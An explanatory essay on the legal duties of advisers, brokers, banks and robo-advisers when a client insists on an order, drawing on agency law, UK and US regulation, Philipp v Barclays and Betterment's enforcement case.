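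### Where the idea of adopting ends comes from

The SEC took its phrase about adopting the principal's ends from *The Fiduciary Obligation as the Adoption of Ends* (Laby, 2008). Laby, a law professor, was arguing against "contractualists", who see fiduciary duties as the terms the two sides would have agreed on if bargaining cost nothing. In their view, duties of loyalty and care are convenient defaults that the parties can generally replace with terms they like better.

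One of Laby's counterexamples is a case about John Marsh and Tom Gentry, partners who bought and sold thoroughbreds. Gentry secretly bought two of the partnership's horses through a third person. For one of them, Champagne Woman, the other bidders stopped at $60,000 and Gentry's agent bid $135,000. A dissenting judge pointed out that Marsh was better off with Gentry as the buyer. The Kentucky court still refused to uphold the sales, because a partner has a right to know when his partner is the buyer. Laby takes this as evidence that courts do not simply look for the deal that makes the parties richest. By the same reasoning, a manager that secretly ignored Ana's order could not defend itself by showing her a higher balance.

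Laby's own account draws on Immanuel Kant, who distinguished narrow duties, which mostly forbid particular acts, from open-ended duties to pursue some end. A fiduciary's duty is open-ended. A roofer has done the job when the roof is on, while a lawyer can lose a case and still have served the client well if she learned what the client wanted and used her skill to pursue it. Laby calls this "a happy marriage of the principal's ends and the fiduciary's expertise". This is why nobody should judge Ana's manager only by what share prices do next.

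Fiduciary duty also gives motive a larger role than an ordinary contract does. Galoob and Leib (2014), in *Intentions, Compliance, and Fiduciary Obligations*, point out that a person can keep a promise by accident, just by behaving as promised, and argue that fiduciary obligations can't be met this way. If a manager sold Ana's shares because it profits from idle cash, it would have carried out her order without being loyal to her, even if selling happened to be what she needed.

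It is hard to adopt someone's ends, though, when it is unclear how broadly to describe them. Ana wants cash today, retirement at 65 and a secure old age. If the manager takes a secure old age as her end, it can present almost any refusal as loyalty. If it takes cash today as her end, no order she gives can be unwise. Laby's theory does not settle which description to use. It even leaves room for a fiduciary to disregard details of a written mandate that look like accidental obstacles to the principal's larger goal, and an overconfident manager might see "sell everything" as such an obstacle. In *The Fiduciary Structure of Investment Management Regulation*, Laby (2017) accepts that there is "no clear answer" to what loyalty and care precisely require, and argues that much of the regulation of investment managers responds to that uncertainty.

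Laby thinks that once the relationship is under way, control of the principal's affairs passes to the fiduciary. This describes a trustee well, but it is less accurate for an agent whose principal can send new orders from her phone.

### If Ana insists

The SEC describes an adviser as the client's agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law that judges treat as highly authoritative, sets out an agent's duties. Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit. Section 8.09 adds a duty "to comply with all lawful instructions received from the principal", with no exception for instructions the agent thinks foolish.

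DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, treats obedience as part of loyalty, though the two duties seem to conflict when an instruction looks harmful. The agent uses loyalty as the benchmark for interpreting the instruction. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, describes an agent as "an extension of the principal", unlike fiduciaries who stand in for someone and act in that person's best interests. As the Restatement's reporter, DeMott was responsible for drafting it, so this reading is close to official.

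An agent has some room to interpret its instructions. Under section 2.02, it may do what the principal's words express or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them at the time. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a teaching text, gives the example of someone hired to drive a package across the country, who may buy petrol with the principal's money but not a games console. If the agent knows what the principal meant, it must follow that meaning. Otherwise, it must read her words as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context and its duty to her.

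When Ana's first message arrives, the manager may reasonably ask whether "everything" includes her bonds, and whether she remembers the letter in which she told it to wait. It must also make a reasonable effort to give her the facts it has that are relevant to its job. If it knows that the report about her fund company is false, it has to tell her. But once she has replied, "Yes, everything, today, and forget the letter," her instruction is clear, and an agent that still kept the shares would be disobeying her, whatever reasons it gave.

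A manager that won't sell could instead resign and let Ana take her account to someone who will. Either side can end an agency relationship at any time by telling the other, even if that breaks a contract. But the manager cannot stop acting without telling Ana. DeMott argues that an agent who abandons a principal without notice breaches the duty of loyalty, and in a falling market Ana could lose more from not being told than from the sale.

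The same rules weaken Ana's letter. DeMott notes that a principal can give new binding instructions even if they break an earlier agreement with the agent, and concludes that agency law respects people's changes of mind more than other areas of law may. The letter can help the manager interpret an ambiguous order and is a good reason to pause and ask, but it does not override Ana's new instructions once she has clearly withdrawn it.

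A firm might try to make the five-day wait binding by reserving the right to it in the contract. Auction houses reserve the right to consult experts even if a painting's seller objects, and a broker that has lent a client money can sell the client's shares to protect the loan. Both are using contractual rights that lie outside their duties as agents. A waiting period would be an unusual use of such a right, because the firm would be claiming it against Ana in order to protect her. She could also still dismiss the firm as her manager.

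Under section 8.06, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal only if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and deals fairly. The consent must also cover a specific act or a type of act that both could expect. A client who ticks a box allowing the manager to "act in my best interest as it sees fit" has agreed to little that is specific.

### People who cannot give orders, and people whose orders do not bind

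Suppose Ana has a stroke and cannot manage her affairs. An agent's authority normally ends when the agent learns that its principal has permanently lost capacity, unless the principal signed a document beforehand, usually a power of attorney, that keeps the authority in force. Many states have enacted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model law written by the Uniform Law Commission. Under section 114, the person holding the power must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and must otherwise act in her best interest.

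If Ana's brother holds her power of attorney and she often told him that she meant to keep her shares through any fall in the market, he should leave them alone, even if he would rather move her into cash. He would have to work out what was best for her only if he didn't know what she expected. Her known wishes therefore come first even when she can no longer express them, although he can set aside an expectation that makes no sense, because the duty covers only "reasonable" ones.

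A trustee, by contrast, can usually decline a beneficiary's instruction. If Ana's aunt had instead left the $340,000 in trust, to pay Ana an income until she was 65 and the capital afterwards, the trustee would have to run the trust solely in Ana's interest, but according to the terms her aunt wrote. A message from Ana saying "sell everything" would be a request. The trustee should consider what it reveals about her needs, but could then decide to keep the shares. The terms of some trusts do make the trustee subject to a beneficiary's control, but the trustee is then also the beneficiary's agent.

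Ana could use a trust to bind herself in a way her letter cannot. She would have to hand the $340,000 to a trustee, write terms that forbid selling after a fall, and give up the power to change them. The trustee could then refuse her panicked order to sell, but might also have to refuse her the money for the house unless the terms allowed it.

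## What may brokers, banks and advisers do when a customer insists?

Under agency law, Ana's adviser must obey a clear and lawful order or resign. Regulators and courts have written more detailed rules for firms whose customers insist. Some of these rules let the firm carry out the order without comment, while others let it hold the customer's money for weeks.

### Orders nobody recommended

An American broker has the fewest duties when the trade was the customer's own idea. The SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) sets the standard that brokers must meet when they recommend a trade or an investment strategy to a retail customer. If Ana tells her broker to sell everything without asking for advice, her order is "unsolicited". The broker has recommended nothing, so the regulation does not apply and the broker may carry out the order.

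A broker may also sell a customer's shares if it has just advised her to keep them. Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest and Issues Interpretive Release* (2019), a law firm's summary, notes that the regulation does not require a broker to refuse an order that contradicts its recommendation. The broker would need good reasons for advising her to keep the shares, but would not have to show that selling was in her best interest.

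One drawback is that brokers have a reason to keep quiet. If a broker sees Ana about to sell at a bad moment and recommends that she wait, it takes on duties under the regulation that it would avoid by saying nothing. But if its app had suggested selling, the broker would struggle to avoid those duties by calling her order unsolicited.

### A warning the customer can ignore

European law requires more of firms that give no advice. Under MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, a firm must ask a customer about her knowledge and experience before it sells her a complex product. If her answers suggest that the product is inappropriate, the firm must warn her. If she won't answer, it must warn her that it cannot tell. She can still ask to go ahead, and the firm then decides whether to accept. It must record the warning, her request and its decision.

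Britain kept these rules when it left the EU. *PS25/13* (2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, deals with moving the detailed requirements into the FCA's own handbook. The FCA had proposed to leave their substance unchanged at first.

The appropriateness test assesses whether a customer understands the product. A customer who has traded leveraged contracts for ten years will probably pass it, even if she is about to stake all her retirement savings on one. Ana's sale would usually involve no test, because a firm may skip it for listed shares and other simple products when the customer initiates the trade, provided it tells her that it is doing so.

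### Insistent clients

A British firm that has advised its client needs to do more than show her a standard warning. The FCA's *COBS 9.5A Additional guidance for firms with insistent clients* (2018) covers a client who receives a personal recommendation, decides on a different transaction and wants the firm to arrange it. Suppose a British adviser recommended that Ana sell a third of her shares, and she still wants to sell them all. The process would run as follows:

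1. The adviser tells her that it has not recommended selling everything, and explains why. It also sets out the risks of her plan in a way that she can understand.
2. It asks her to acknowledge that the sale goes against its recommendation and that it is acting at her request. Where possible, she should do this in her own words.
3. It keeps a record of its advice, the process it followed, its communications with her and her acknowledgement.
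4. It carries out the sale, or declines to.

Asking for Ana's own words is sensible, because a ticked box shows little about what she understood. The guidance does not tell the adviser to ask for her reasons, but an adviser that did might learn about her sister's house and change its recommendation. If Ana still insists and wants advice on where to keep the cash, the adviser can give it, but should make clear that its original advice still stands.

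The guidance does not oblige a firm to go ahead. WealthBriefing's *When customers refuse to follow compliant personal recommendations*, written when the FCA was proposing the guidance, reported that some firms would not act for insistent clients. Many pension providers also refused transfers that an adviser had not recommended. British law requires people to take advice before they give up a guaranteed pension worth more than £30,000. If no provider will accept the transfer without favourable advice, these customers in practice have to follow the advice they receive.

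Since 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required British firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A customer's loss is not automatically a breach, because a firm need not protect her from a product's inherent risks if it reasonably believes that she understood and accepted them.

The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains that the Duty also requires firms to include "appropriate friction", so that customers have a chance to understand their options and the risks, but without putting unreasonable barriers in their way. A firm could reasonably show Ana a screen with what selling could cost or save her, but making her fill in three forms and wait two hours on the phone would be an unreasonable barrier.

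### Mrs Philipp's £700,000

A bank promises less than an adviser does, as the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) shows. In February 2018 a fraudster contacted Dr Robin Philipp, claiming to work for the FCA alongside the National Crime Agency. The caller described an investigation into fraud at HSBC and Tilney, the investment firm that held much of Dr Philipp's savings. Dr Philipp and his wife, Fiona, came to believe they had to move their money to "safe accounts".

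On 5 March Dr Philipp had £950,000 moved from Tilney to his wife's current account at Barclays. A detective visited the couple that day to warn them that she believed someone was defrauding them, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. Some of the fraudster's calls appeared to come from the National Crime Agency's number or the detective's own mobile.

On 10 March the couple went to a Barclays branch, where Mrs Philipp ordered a transfer of £400,000 to a company's account in the United Arab Emirates. Her husband told the cashier, falsely, that he had dealt with the company before. Three days later she sent £300,000 to another company in the Emirates. Barclays telephoned her before making each payment, and she confirmed that she wanted to go ahead.

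The bank froze her account as soon as the police contacted it on 16 March. Three days later, she tried to send the remaining £250,000. When the bank refused, the couple invented an urgent contract to get the block lifted. They realised the truth only after the detective's third visit, on 26 March. By then they had lost £700,000, most of their life savings.

Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that Barclays had a duty not to carry out her orders if it had reasonable grounds to believe that someone was defrauding her. The High Court dismissed the claim and the Court of Appeal revived it, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that the bank owed her no such duty. Lord Leggatt wrote that a bank's duty to carry out a customer's authorised payment is strict, and that it need not concern itself with "the wisdom or risks of its customer's payment decisions".

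Mrs Philipp's lawyers relied on a line of cases named after *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, in which a company's chairman had used his authority over its account to steal from it. Under these cases, a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect the person giving an order must check that the customer has authorised it before carrying it out. The court held that this rule did not apply to Mrs Philipp because she was the customer and had given the orders herself.

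The lawyers also argued that she had never really intended to pay criminals. Lord Leggatt replied that an intention based on a mistaken belief is still real. The same distinction separates two of the explanations for Ana's message. She did intend to sell everything if a caller tricked her into it, but not if she left out a fund's name by accident.

The court regarded whether victims should bear these losses as a question of social policy for regulators, the government and Parliament.

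### When a bank may hold back

The court recognised several limits on the duty to pay. A bank need not break the law for a customer, but a reasonable fear of liability does not justify refusing a payment. The court cited a New Zealand bank that withheld a payment because it suspected a breach of trust, and lost in court because there was no evidence of one. Suspicion is enough in money laundering cases, because a British bank commits an offence if it moves money it suspects is criminal property without first getting authorisation.

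A bank must also take reasonable care over unclear orders. In a 1920s case, a customer sent a telegram to stop a cheque, giving the right payee and amount but the wrong cheque number. The Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked what he meant. The House of Lords later found that the bank had not been careless, but did not doubt the principle. A bank may also have to make inquiries before acting if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her money.

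One possible exception is when the bank knows something the customer doesn't. An Australian judge gave the example of a carrier told to leave goods on a particular loading platform, which arrives to find the factory on fire. Nobody would expect it to follow the order literally. The Supreme Court left open whether this is the right test for banks, but said that a bank with reliable information from the police may be right to tell the customer and check whether she still wants to pay.

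This test would not have stopped Mrs Philipp's first two payments. The amounts, the destination and the unfamiliar companies might have looked suspicious to Barclays, but she knew about them too. Under the same test, a firm would have a reason to pause and tell Ana if it knew the report about her fund company was false, but not if it only thought shares would recover, because that is a forecast.

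Barclays could block the third payment because its contract allowed but did not require it to refuse payments that it reasonably thought were connected to fraud. Without that term, Mrs Philipp might have been able to sue the bank for any loss the refusal caused her. The court added that a bank could agree in its contract not to pay when it believes that a fraudster has tricked the customer.

The court also allowed her to pursue one smaller claim, that Barclays should have tried to recall the money sooner. The bank did not try until 31 May, about two months after she reported the fraud.

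### Refunds and delays in Britain

Parliament changed who pays for such fraud, which is called authorised push payment (APP) fraud because the customer herself tells the bank to send the money. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund victims unless the customer was grossly negligent, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. The sending and receiving banks normally split the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) gives the maximum refund as £85,000 per claim.

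The scheme has large gaps. It excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, and banks can deduct up to £100 from a refund unless the customer is vulnerable. The Supreme Court pointed out in its summary of *Philipp (Respondent) v Barclays Bank UK PLC (Appellant)* (2023) that the scheme would not have covered the Philipps, because their money went abroad.

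Refunds give the bank a financial reason to look harder at suspicious payments, but they don't invalidate the customer's order or require the bank to refuse it. In the first 18 months, banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR (2026)), which oversees the scheme. Some people had predicted that customers would become reckless once banks covered their losses.

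The scheme also seems to have reduced fraud. The PSR reports Frontier's estimate that the scheme cut losses by £73 million a year. It also reports that banks now refund 97% of claims that fall within the scheme, but only 65% of all claims. According to industry figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026), APP losses still rose by 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million. That total includes fraud outside the scheme, so the two findings are compatible. The regulator planned to consult in December 2026 on treating victims more consistently, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

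Since 30 October 2024, banks have also had more time to investigate, and can delay a domestic sterling payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. The FCA says the bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reason, and pay as soon as it has established that it should.

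The FCA warns that an unusual payment is "not necessarily suspicious", since most people occasionally make one. Buying half a house would be unusual for Ana, and a bank that delayed the payment could cause her trouble. The bank would have to cover any interest and late-payment charges that resulted directly from the delay, but not the loss from an investment she missed because of it.

A bank may use the time to try to talk the customer out of paying. Some firms had asked the FCA to confirm this because a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by sending the money through another bank. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* observes that British payment rules assume a person makes the decision, so neither the refunds nor the delays were designed with AI agents in mind.

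### Holds on older and impaired customers' accounts

American brokers can stop a customer's order for much longer, but only for certain customers. Under FINRA's Rule 2165, a broker may place a temporary hold if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a "specified adult". InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days* defines this as anyone aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whom the broker reasonably believes to have an impairment. At 61, Ana would be covered only if she seemed impaired.

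The rule originally covered only money or securities leaving the account. The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change To Amend Rule 2165* (2022) extended it to trades. Stopping the transfer defeats most frauds, but a sale can itself do harm, for example by creating a large tax bill.

A hold under FINRA Rule 2165 can last 15 business days, and the broker can extend it by 10, according to JD Supra's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2165*. The broker can add 30 more if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court, for a total of 55 business days, or 11 weeks. The rule permits holds but doesn't require them, and it doesn't authorize a broker to stop a trade just because the customer is likely to lose money on it.

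FINRA wants to expand these powers. In August 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a maximum hold of 145 business days, about 29 weeks, when the authorities need more time. FINRA (2026) also proposed a new Rule 2166, which would let brokers delay a trade or withdrawal by up to 10 business days for a customer of any age if they reasonably believe fraud is involved. The rule would cover Ana. The SEC has not yet approved either change.

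Long holds can hurt the people they are meant to protect. If Ana were 66 and her broker wrongly suspected her sister of exploiting her, she could lose the house because of an 11-week hold. During FINRA's consultation, Chris Iacovella, who runs the industry group ASA, objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who had done nothing wrong.

### What counts as a reason to interfere

Under these rules, a firm's power to interfere depends mainly on whether it has reason to suspect that the customer does not understand the order, has been deceived or lacks the capacity to give it.

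| What the firm has reason to doubt | Example | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the order is wise | Ana knows the facts and sells out of fear. | Carry it out, after explaining the risks if it has advised her, or decline to act where its terms allow. |
| What the order means | "Everything" might not include her bonds. | Ask her. A bank that doesn't may be careless. |
| Whether she understands the product | She orders a leveraged contract for the first time. | In Europe, warn her and then decide whether to accept the order. |
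| Whether someone has deceived her | A caller told her to move her money to a "safe account". | In Britain, delay a domestic payment by up to four business days. |
| Whether she can protect herself | She is 70, and a new friend is directing her withdrawals. | In the United States, hold the money for up to 55 business days if the broker reasonably believes that the friend is exploiting her. |

The pattern resembles soft paternalism. It also fits what firms can find out, since a bank can check whether a payee is genuine much more easily than it can predict share prices. Age is a cruder test because many 70-year-olds manage their money well, but Rule 2165 also requires the firm to have a reasonable belief that someone is exploiting the customer.

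In some cases, even an informed customer who insists cannot go ahead. In 2019 the FCA banned firms from selling retail customers binary options, which are bets that pay either a fixed sum or nothing. Even a retail customer who understood them could no longer buy them from a British firm. Pension providers can also block an informed client by refusing a transfer unless an adviser has recommended it. But a product ban applies to every retail customer, so no firm has to judge whether a particular person is choosing badly.

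Ana's firm therefore has much less power to intervene when she is frightened than when a fraudster has called her. If she understands what she may lose and still wants to sell, a firm that has advised her can explain its objections, ask her to acknowledge them and offer to sell less. It cannot treat her distress as evidence of fraud, because frightened customers often decide on their own to sell after prices fall.

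## How do robo-advisers learn what a client wants, and can the client overrule them?

A human adviser who received Ana's order could phone her and ask what had happened, but a robo-adviser usually has to assess it against the answers she gave when she opened the account. It also uses those answers to set how much of her money goes into shares, and how easily she can change that depends on the firm's settings.

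### From answers to trades

The process usually runs as follows, according to Megan Ji's *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*:

1. Ana fills in the online questionnaire.
2. An algorithm works out a portfolio from her answers, often by giving her a risk score and matching it to one of several model portfolios.
3. The service buys the portfolio, mostly in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which trade like shares and usually track a market index.
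4. It rebalances the account when rising or falling prices move it away from the planned mix.
5. If the account is taxable, it may also sell investments at a loss to reduce her tax bill.

Human advisers mostly rebalance on fixed dates because they cannot watch every account all day. A robo-adviser can monitor accounts continuously, so it can wait until a holding drifts past a set threshold. With a threshold of seven percentage points, Ana's manager would leave her account alone until shares had fallen by almost 25%, then buy about $24,000 worth.

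Tax-loss harvesting, or selling at a loss for tax reasons, also happens after prices fall. If Ana paid $240,000 for shares now worth $180,000, the service could sell them and immediately buy a similar fund. She would have a $60,000 loss to set against other income, and unlike the sale she has ordered, this one would keep her $180,000 in the market. US tax rules disallow the loss if she buys a "substantially identical" investment within 30 days before or after the sale, so the replacement might track a different index.

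### How much to hold in shares

Firms differ in how they turn a score into a portfolio. A standard starting point is a formula that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969:

*w* = (expected excess return) / (risk aversion × variance)

Here *w* is the fraction of the portfolio to hold in shares. The expected excess return is how much more shares should earn each year than a safe investment. Variance is the square of volatility, which measures how widely returns swing from year to year. Risk aversion measures how much the client dislikes those swings, with a higher number for a more cautious client.

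The formula balances the expected return from shares against their risk. Holding a fraction *w* in shares adds *w* × excess return, and the penalty for risk is ½ × risk aversion × *w*² × variance. Because the penalty grows with the square of *w*, each equal increase in *w* adds the same expected return as the one before but a larger penalty. The formula gives the fraction at which the added penalty equals the added return.

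Shares with a volatility of 16% have a variance of 0.16², or 0.0256. If their excess return is 5%, a client with a risk aversion of 4 should hold 0.05 / (4 × 0.0256), or about 49%, in shares. A client with a risk aversion of 2 should hold about 98%.

| Risk aversion | In shares, if the excess return is 5% | In shares, if it is 3% | Loss on $400,000 if shares fall by 25% (5% case) |
|---|---|---|---|
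| 2 | 98% | 59% | $98,000 |
| 3 | 65% | 39% | $65,000 |
| 4 | 49% | 29% | $49,000 |
| 6 | 33% | 20% | $33,000 |

Ana's 60% corresponds to a risk aversion of about 3.3. If one misread answer put a client at 2 when she was at 4, it would double her risk. By the formula's measure, she would be no better off than if she held no shares, because the deduction for risk would cancel out the 4.9% a year that the shares should add. The opposite mistake does less harm, because a client who should hold 98% in shares but holds 49% still gets three-quarters of the benefit. A firm that is unsure about an answer therefore has some reason to recommend fewer shares.

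Ana's attitude to risk is only one of the three inputs, and the firm estimates the other two. If it expected an excess return of 3% instead of 5%, a client with a risk aversion of 4 would hold 29% in shares instead of 49%. Two firms could therefore assign Ana the same risk aversion and still give her very different portfolios. The formula also has no term for her age or the date she needs the money, so a firm has to allow for those separately.

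### Willing to take risk, and able to

To match Ana's portfolio to both her risk tolerance and her risk capacity, a firm has to measure both, and not all firms do. In February 2017, SEC staff issued guidance for robo-advisers, which the law firm Morgan Lewis reprinted in full in its *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The staff had seen services that recommended a portfolio based only on the client's age, income and goals. A firm can partly judge from those facts how much Ana can afford to lose, but it can learn almost nothing about how she would feel if she lost it.

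When a firm measures both a client's ability and willingness to bear risk, the results can disagree. Ana's savings and retirement date might support 70% in shares, while her answers about losses support only 40%. The firm could average the two, but 55% is still more than she is willing to bear, and she may well sell when the market next falls. Using the lower figure fits the SEC's standard better, because a client has to be both able and willing to bear the risk. It would also protect a man of 64 who enjoys risk but has almost no savings.

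The lower figure also carries a risk, since a portfolio with 40% in shares may not grow fast enough for Ana to retire at 65. The firm should tell her this when she signs up, while she can still save more or change her plans. It should also keep both figures on file. If it stores only a combined score, nobody looking at her account when markets fall will know that her tolerance was in doubt from the start.

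### What the questions measure

The lawyer Melanie Fein was an early critic of these questionnaires. In *Robo-Advisors*, Fein (2015) lists typical questions that one user encountered. They include whether the word "risk" makes the client feel worried, feel indifferent or see an opportunity, and whether she has ever lost 20% or more of her investments in a year. The client also has to say whether she would sell everything, do nothing or buy more after such a loss.

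The question about the word "risk" measures mood, and the one about past losses measures experience. Only the last question is about the decision Ana now faces, and to answer it she had to predict her own behaviour. She could honestly have ticked "do nothing" in a calm year. When Fein wrote, robo-advisers had operated only in a rising market, so they had had little chance to compare such predictions with what clients did in a long market fall.

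A question can also miss the fact that matters most. In a 2015 joint alert that Fein quotes, the SEC and FINRA warned that a tool might use a client's age alone to estimate how long she will invest, and overlook that she needs some of the money in a few years to buy a home. That estimate would be wrong for Ana if she is buying her sister's half of the house.

Reversing the order of the answers in the Chinese trial shifted risk scores by an average of 3.35 points, which gives some idea of how large the errors in a score can be. If a firm spread the trial's scale evenly from 0% to 100% in shares, that shift would add about five percentage points of shares, or $20,000 on a $400,000 account. This is far less than the doubling in the formula, partly because the survey had 11 questions and no single answer determined the score. A single wrong answer does the most harm when a firm asks very few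 questions. The trial measured only how wording affects answers, so it cannot show how well even a carefully ordered questionnaire predicts who will sell.

### What SEC staff asked for in 2017

The SEC staff raised a similar concern in its guidance. Some questionnaires did not let clients explain their answers, and some services did not let advisers ask follow-up questions. The staff suggested that firms consider whether their questions are clear and collect enough information to support both the first recommendation and later advice. Pop-up explanations or examples might help clients understand the questions.

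They also suggested two ways to deal with inconsistent answers. The questionnaire could alert the client and invite her to reconsider, or the firm's systems could flag the answers for someone to review. If Ana said that she would need all her money in four years and also that she would buy more shares after a 20% loss, either method should catch the contradiction. The alert is cheaper, but she may change whichever answer is easier to change. A reviewer could ask which one she meant.

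Many robo-advisers let clients choose a portfolio other than the recommended one, but some gave them no chance to discuss the choice with an adviser. The staff said these firms should consider explaining why they think another portfolio suits the client's goals better, perhaps in a pop-up box that points out the mismatch. They did not tell firms to block the choice, so a client can read the warning and still take the riskier portfolio. An insistent client in Britain can also go against advice, but she has to acknowledge in her own words that she is doing so.

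Firms must meet the underlying duty of care, but most of the guidance consists of suggestions because the staff recognised that firms could meet their duties in different ways.

### What examiners found in 2021

Four years later, the SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) reported that nearly all the firms examined had received a deficiency letter, which lists problems for a firm to correct but does not establish that clients lost money. Some firms based their advice on "just a few data points", according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021). Many also failed to check from time to time whether a client's finances or goals had changed.

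Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), a law firm's summary of the alert, reports that many firms did not test whether their software's advice matched clients' objectives. Weak supervision raised the risk of coding errors, faulty rebalancing and software that could not handle unusual markets. Some firms, however, tested their algorithms at least every quarter.

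The examiners also looked at whether clients could impose their own restrictions. A service that manages thousands of accounts similarly can look like an investment fund, which would have to register and follow stricter rules. To avoid being treated as a fund, many firms rely on an SEC rule that protects them if, among other things, they treat clients individually and let them set reasonable restrictions. For example, Ana might ask her manager not to buy tobacco stocks.

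According to Dechert, some firms prohibited such restrictions. Others required clients who wanted one to switch to a different model portfolio, or warned them of "negative consequences" without explaining what they were. A client can't use such a warning to decide unless it includes how much the restriction might cost her or how it would change her risk.

### Overruling the software

Clients can usually reject a recommendation in several ways, such as by choosing another portfolio or withdrawing their money, but firms often limit the choices. One contract that Fein examined let clients set their own allocation, but they had to contact the firm outside its app and use only investments the firm had picked. Ji reports that when the brokerage Charles Schwab launched its robo-adviser in 2015, clients could choose a strategy but could not remove the 7% to 30% that it held in cash. A client who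 wanted to hold less cash had to choose another strategy or leave.

New investors may not use even a completely free choice, since they often keep whatever allocation a platform starts them on. This is a reason to ask them to make an active choice at the start. Later, when Ana is about to sell, the firm could show her the tax she would owe, which would be more useful than a general warning about panic. For example, if she had paid $130,000 for shares now worth $180,000, selling them in a taxable account would mean a gain of $50,000 and, at a 15% rate, a tax bill of $7,500. The firm can calculate that bill before the sale, but it can't calculate the future price of the shares. It could then let her confirm the order.

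The morning after Britain voted to leave the European Union in June 2016, Betterment, one of the largest independent robo-advisers, stopped all trading on its platform for about two and a half hours, according to Ji. The company said it was protecting clients from panicked decisions that would lead to poor prices and higher trading costs. Many clients did not realise that their orders would wait until Betterment's trading team thought markets had returned to normal, and some were furious when they found out.

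Betterment's concern about prices and costs justifies the halt better than its concern about panic, because a client gets a poor price in a disorderly market whether or not she is panicking. The company could not tell which clients were panicking, so it also stopped those who had good reasons to trade. Telling everyone immediately would have let clients with urgent needs make other arrangements. Eight months later, SEC staff issued guidance suggesting that robo-advisers describe in advance any circumstances in which they might halt trading.

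A firm's software can also overrule a client by mistake. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes two coding errors that turned off tax-loss harvesting for about 760 accounts whose owners had turned it on. One error lasted from November 2015 to June 2018 and the other from April 2016 to January 2019. Betterment learned of one error from a client's question and of the other from an outside adviser's. At least 700 accounts lost a total of about $1.1 million in potential tax benefits.

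Betterment had also been checking accounts for losses every other day while telling clients that it checked daily, and had not explained that the service might work less well for clients who combined its portfolios with those of other managers. The SEC found that more than 25,000 accounts lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits altogether. Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that a setting can be a weak form of control, because a client who turns one on gives a clear instruction but may have no easy way to see whether the firm is following it.

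### Can an algorithm meet the duty of care?

Fein argued that robo-advisers fall short of the standard of care that the law expects of a fiduciary. Federated Investors, a more traditional asset manager with reason to worry about cheap online competition, commissioned the paper. But the paper's strongest evidence came from the contracts of three leading robo-advisers, and does not depend on who paid for it. One contract made the client responsible for deciding whether the investments were in her best interests. Another ran to 140 pages. Fein also pointed out that the services managed each account by a plan based on the questionnaire, and generally ignored what the client owned elsewhere.

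Fein took the standard of care from the Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law under which trustees must consider matters such as a beneficiary's other resources, taxes and need for cash. A service that considers only the account it manages would not meet that standard. But as Ji objected, the law governs trustees, and neither the courts nor the SEC had extended it to investment advisers.

Ji argued that an adviser's duty is more flexible than critics assumed. A human adviser may agree to draw up a single plan, or to manage only part of a client's money. Ji thought a robo-adviser should likewise be able to offer a service without extensive fact-finding or human judgment, provided the client knows what she is getting. Even if the law normally required those things, Ji thought robo-advisers could modify the duty under five conditions from the legal scholar Tamar Frankel. The client must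 be able to contract independently, know about any conflicts of interest, be notified of the change, and consent to it clearly and specifically, and the change must be fair to her.

The argument about the scope of the service is stronger, and the SEC's 2019 interpretation supports it by letting advisers and clients agree on what the adviser will do. The argument about consent depends on clients understanding the limits of an online questionnaire. Ana would know that she had filled in a form, but she might still assume that the firm had considered another retirement account she had mentioned. In 2017, SEC staff warned robo-advisers against giving clients that impression if it was false. Under the 2019 interpretation, clients also cannot waive the fiduciary duty itself.

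In *Algorithms & Fiduciaries*, Lightbourne (2017) compared robo-advisers with the human advisers people actually have, who also rely on questionnaires and on what clients choose to tell them, and who may not hear from a client for long periods. The law professor Laby had objected that a robo-adviser cannot pick up on a passing remark about a possible inheritance or a sick parent who may need care. Lightbourne accepted that an ideal human adviser would do better, but argued that the law sets only a minimum standard, which a robo-adviser can meet if it collects enough information and resolves conflicting answers.

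Regulators at first disagreed about whether automated advisers could meet their fiduciary duties. In 2016 the Massachusetts Securities Division said that fully automated advisers "may be inherently unable" to do so. The SEC has instead registered them and held them to the same duties as other advisers. According to Dechert, examiners in the 2021 inspections did not cite firms with effective compliance programmes for failures in portfolio management. This also counts against the Massachusetts view, because those firms should have failed too if software could not meet the duty of care at all.

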